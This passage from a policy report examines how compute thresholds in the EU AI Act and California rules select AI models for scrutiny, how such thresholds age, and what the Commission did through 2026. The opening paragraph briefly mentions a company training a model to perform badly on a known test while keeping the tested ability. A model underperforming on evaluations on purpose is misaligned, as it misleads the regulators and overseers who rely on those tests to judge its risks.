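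Their main reason is that a company plans a large training run in detail and can estimate the compute before training starts, so a regulator can ask for good security before there is a model to steal. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until at least part of the training is over. Tests are also easier to manipulate than compute. A company could train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the ability the test was meant to detect, whereas a company that cuts its training compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing its data or code.

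Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that in 2024, renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. A threshold at that level spares most universities and small firms.

They think a regulator should use the threshold only as a first filter. A company whose model exceeds it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU uses a similar filter for websites. A service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates for society.

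Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of which deserve close examination, and a compute threshold selects 50 models, including 18 of those 20. Regulators would examine 32 models unnecessarily and miss two, but a random sample of 50 would include only one of the 20 on average. The threshold would work equally well as a filter whether or not compute produced the dangerous abilities, so defending it requires only the claim that compute is a proxy for them.

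The two kinds of error have different consequences. A company whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, though in the EU it can argue for an exemption. A dangerous model below the threshold may get no attention. The number of such models is therefore the most important thing to know about a threshold and the hardest to find out, because nobody has to report them.

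Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, abilities and systemic risk. This is a higher standard than Heim and Koessler's defence meets, since a very crude proxy can be a useful filter but is hard to call a strong predictor.

In their 2024 defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. That reason has weakened, because reinforcement learning now takes a much larger share. The EU and California rules suit this change better than the advice does, because they also count training that the developer does after pre-training. Neither counts the compute used when people run the model, which Hooker considered a serious omission. Bengio and colleagues gave factual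 support for her concern in early 2026, when they found that gains increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, including using more compute for each answer.

Heim and Koessler argued that if every developer can use the same techniques, models trained with more compute will still perform better, and regulators can lower the threshold to account for the general improvement. They doubted that such techniques would let a model match one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute, which shows that a model trained with less compute can perform better when companies adopt the techniques at different times.

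### How a threshold ages

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. After two years, a model that would have taken 10^25 FLOP to train takes about 1.1 × 10^24. It falls well below the EU threshold, although it is as capable as the older model. To keep covering models of that ability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold about ninefold every two years.

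The example is disputed, first because nobody knows how fast the compute requirement falls. At the slowest and fastest rates in the range that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, the compute needed after two years would be about 3 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, respectively. If many of the gains appear only in very large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, no single rate applies to all models. These rates also describe the compute needed to reach a given prediction error. The compute needed for a dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software, might fall faster or slower.

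Even with an agreed rate of improvement in methods, it isn't obvious that regulators should lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that a model of fixed ability may become less dangerous as people learn to defend against it. A lower threshold would also cover more small companies, and cheaper chips would have the same effect even if the threshold didn't change. They conclude that better methods give regulators reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it.

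The wording of the AI Act suggests that its compute threshold should rise over time. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean the most advanced at any given time. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold that keeps pace with them would rise from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years. A threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP over the same period. The two differ by a factor of more than 200. Measuring compute more accurately would not help regulators choose between them, because the choice depends on whether they are worried about a particular ability or about the newest models.

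### What regulators have done since 2025

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which models the Act covers. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into pictures or video. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. It raised the figure tenfold within months, which suggests that the evidence did not point to one obvious number.

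Commission experts had looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, trained with 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens by the 6 × N × D formula, more than fifty times as many tokens as Pythia-1B was trained on. The second condition, about what the model generates, excludes systems that use a lot of compute for one narrow purpose, such as weather forecasting.

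The guidelines also explain how to estimate training compute, which closes some of the loopholes that Hooker described. But under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the company could therefore add nearly 10^25 FLOP of further training, almost as much as the systemic-risk threshold, without taking on those duties.

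The 10^25 figure has proved harder to change. The Commission can amend it without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the figure. It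 was still unchanged in late July.

In July 2024, by Heim and Koessler's count, one model available in the EU had officially passed the threshold and a handful of others probably had. So the threshold has visibly aged by covering more and more models. Hooker expected the opposite problem, that capable small models would escape it. That may also be happening, but a count of the models above the threshold would not show it.

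Regulators have also begun to look beyond compute. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published studies on classifying models by their abilities and by how many people they reach. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission advises that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when officials decide whether to designate it. California requires a state department to review the state's definitions every year from 2027. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would ideally have inspectors check that developers follow an approved argument for why a system is safe. They used a limit on pre-training compute as a substitute because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough, and they expected that future agreements might have to cover later training and use.

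The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Heim and Koessler wanted this kind of closer examination to follow the first filter.

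The Commission does not appear to have announced any designations based on the other criteria. It may still make one, because an alert from its panel of 60 independent experts can start the process. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel has held its first meeting. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. If the list gave a reason for each entry, it would show how often officials found models worth examining that the compute threshold had missed.
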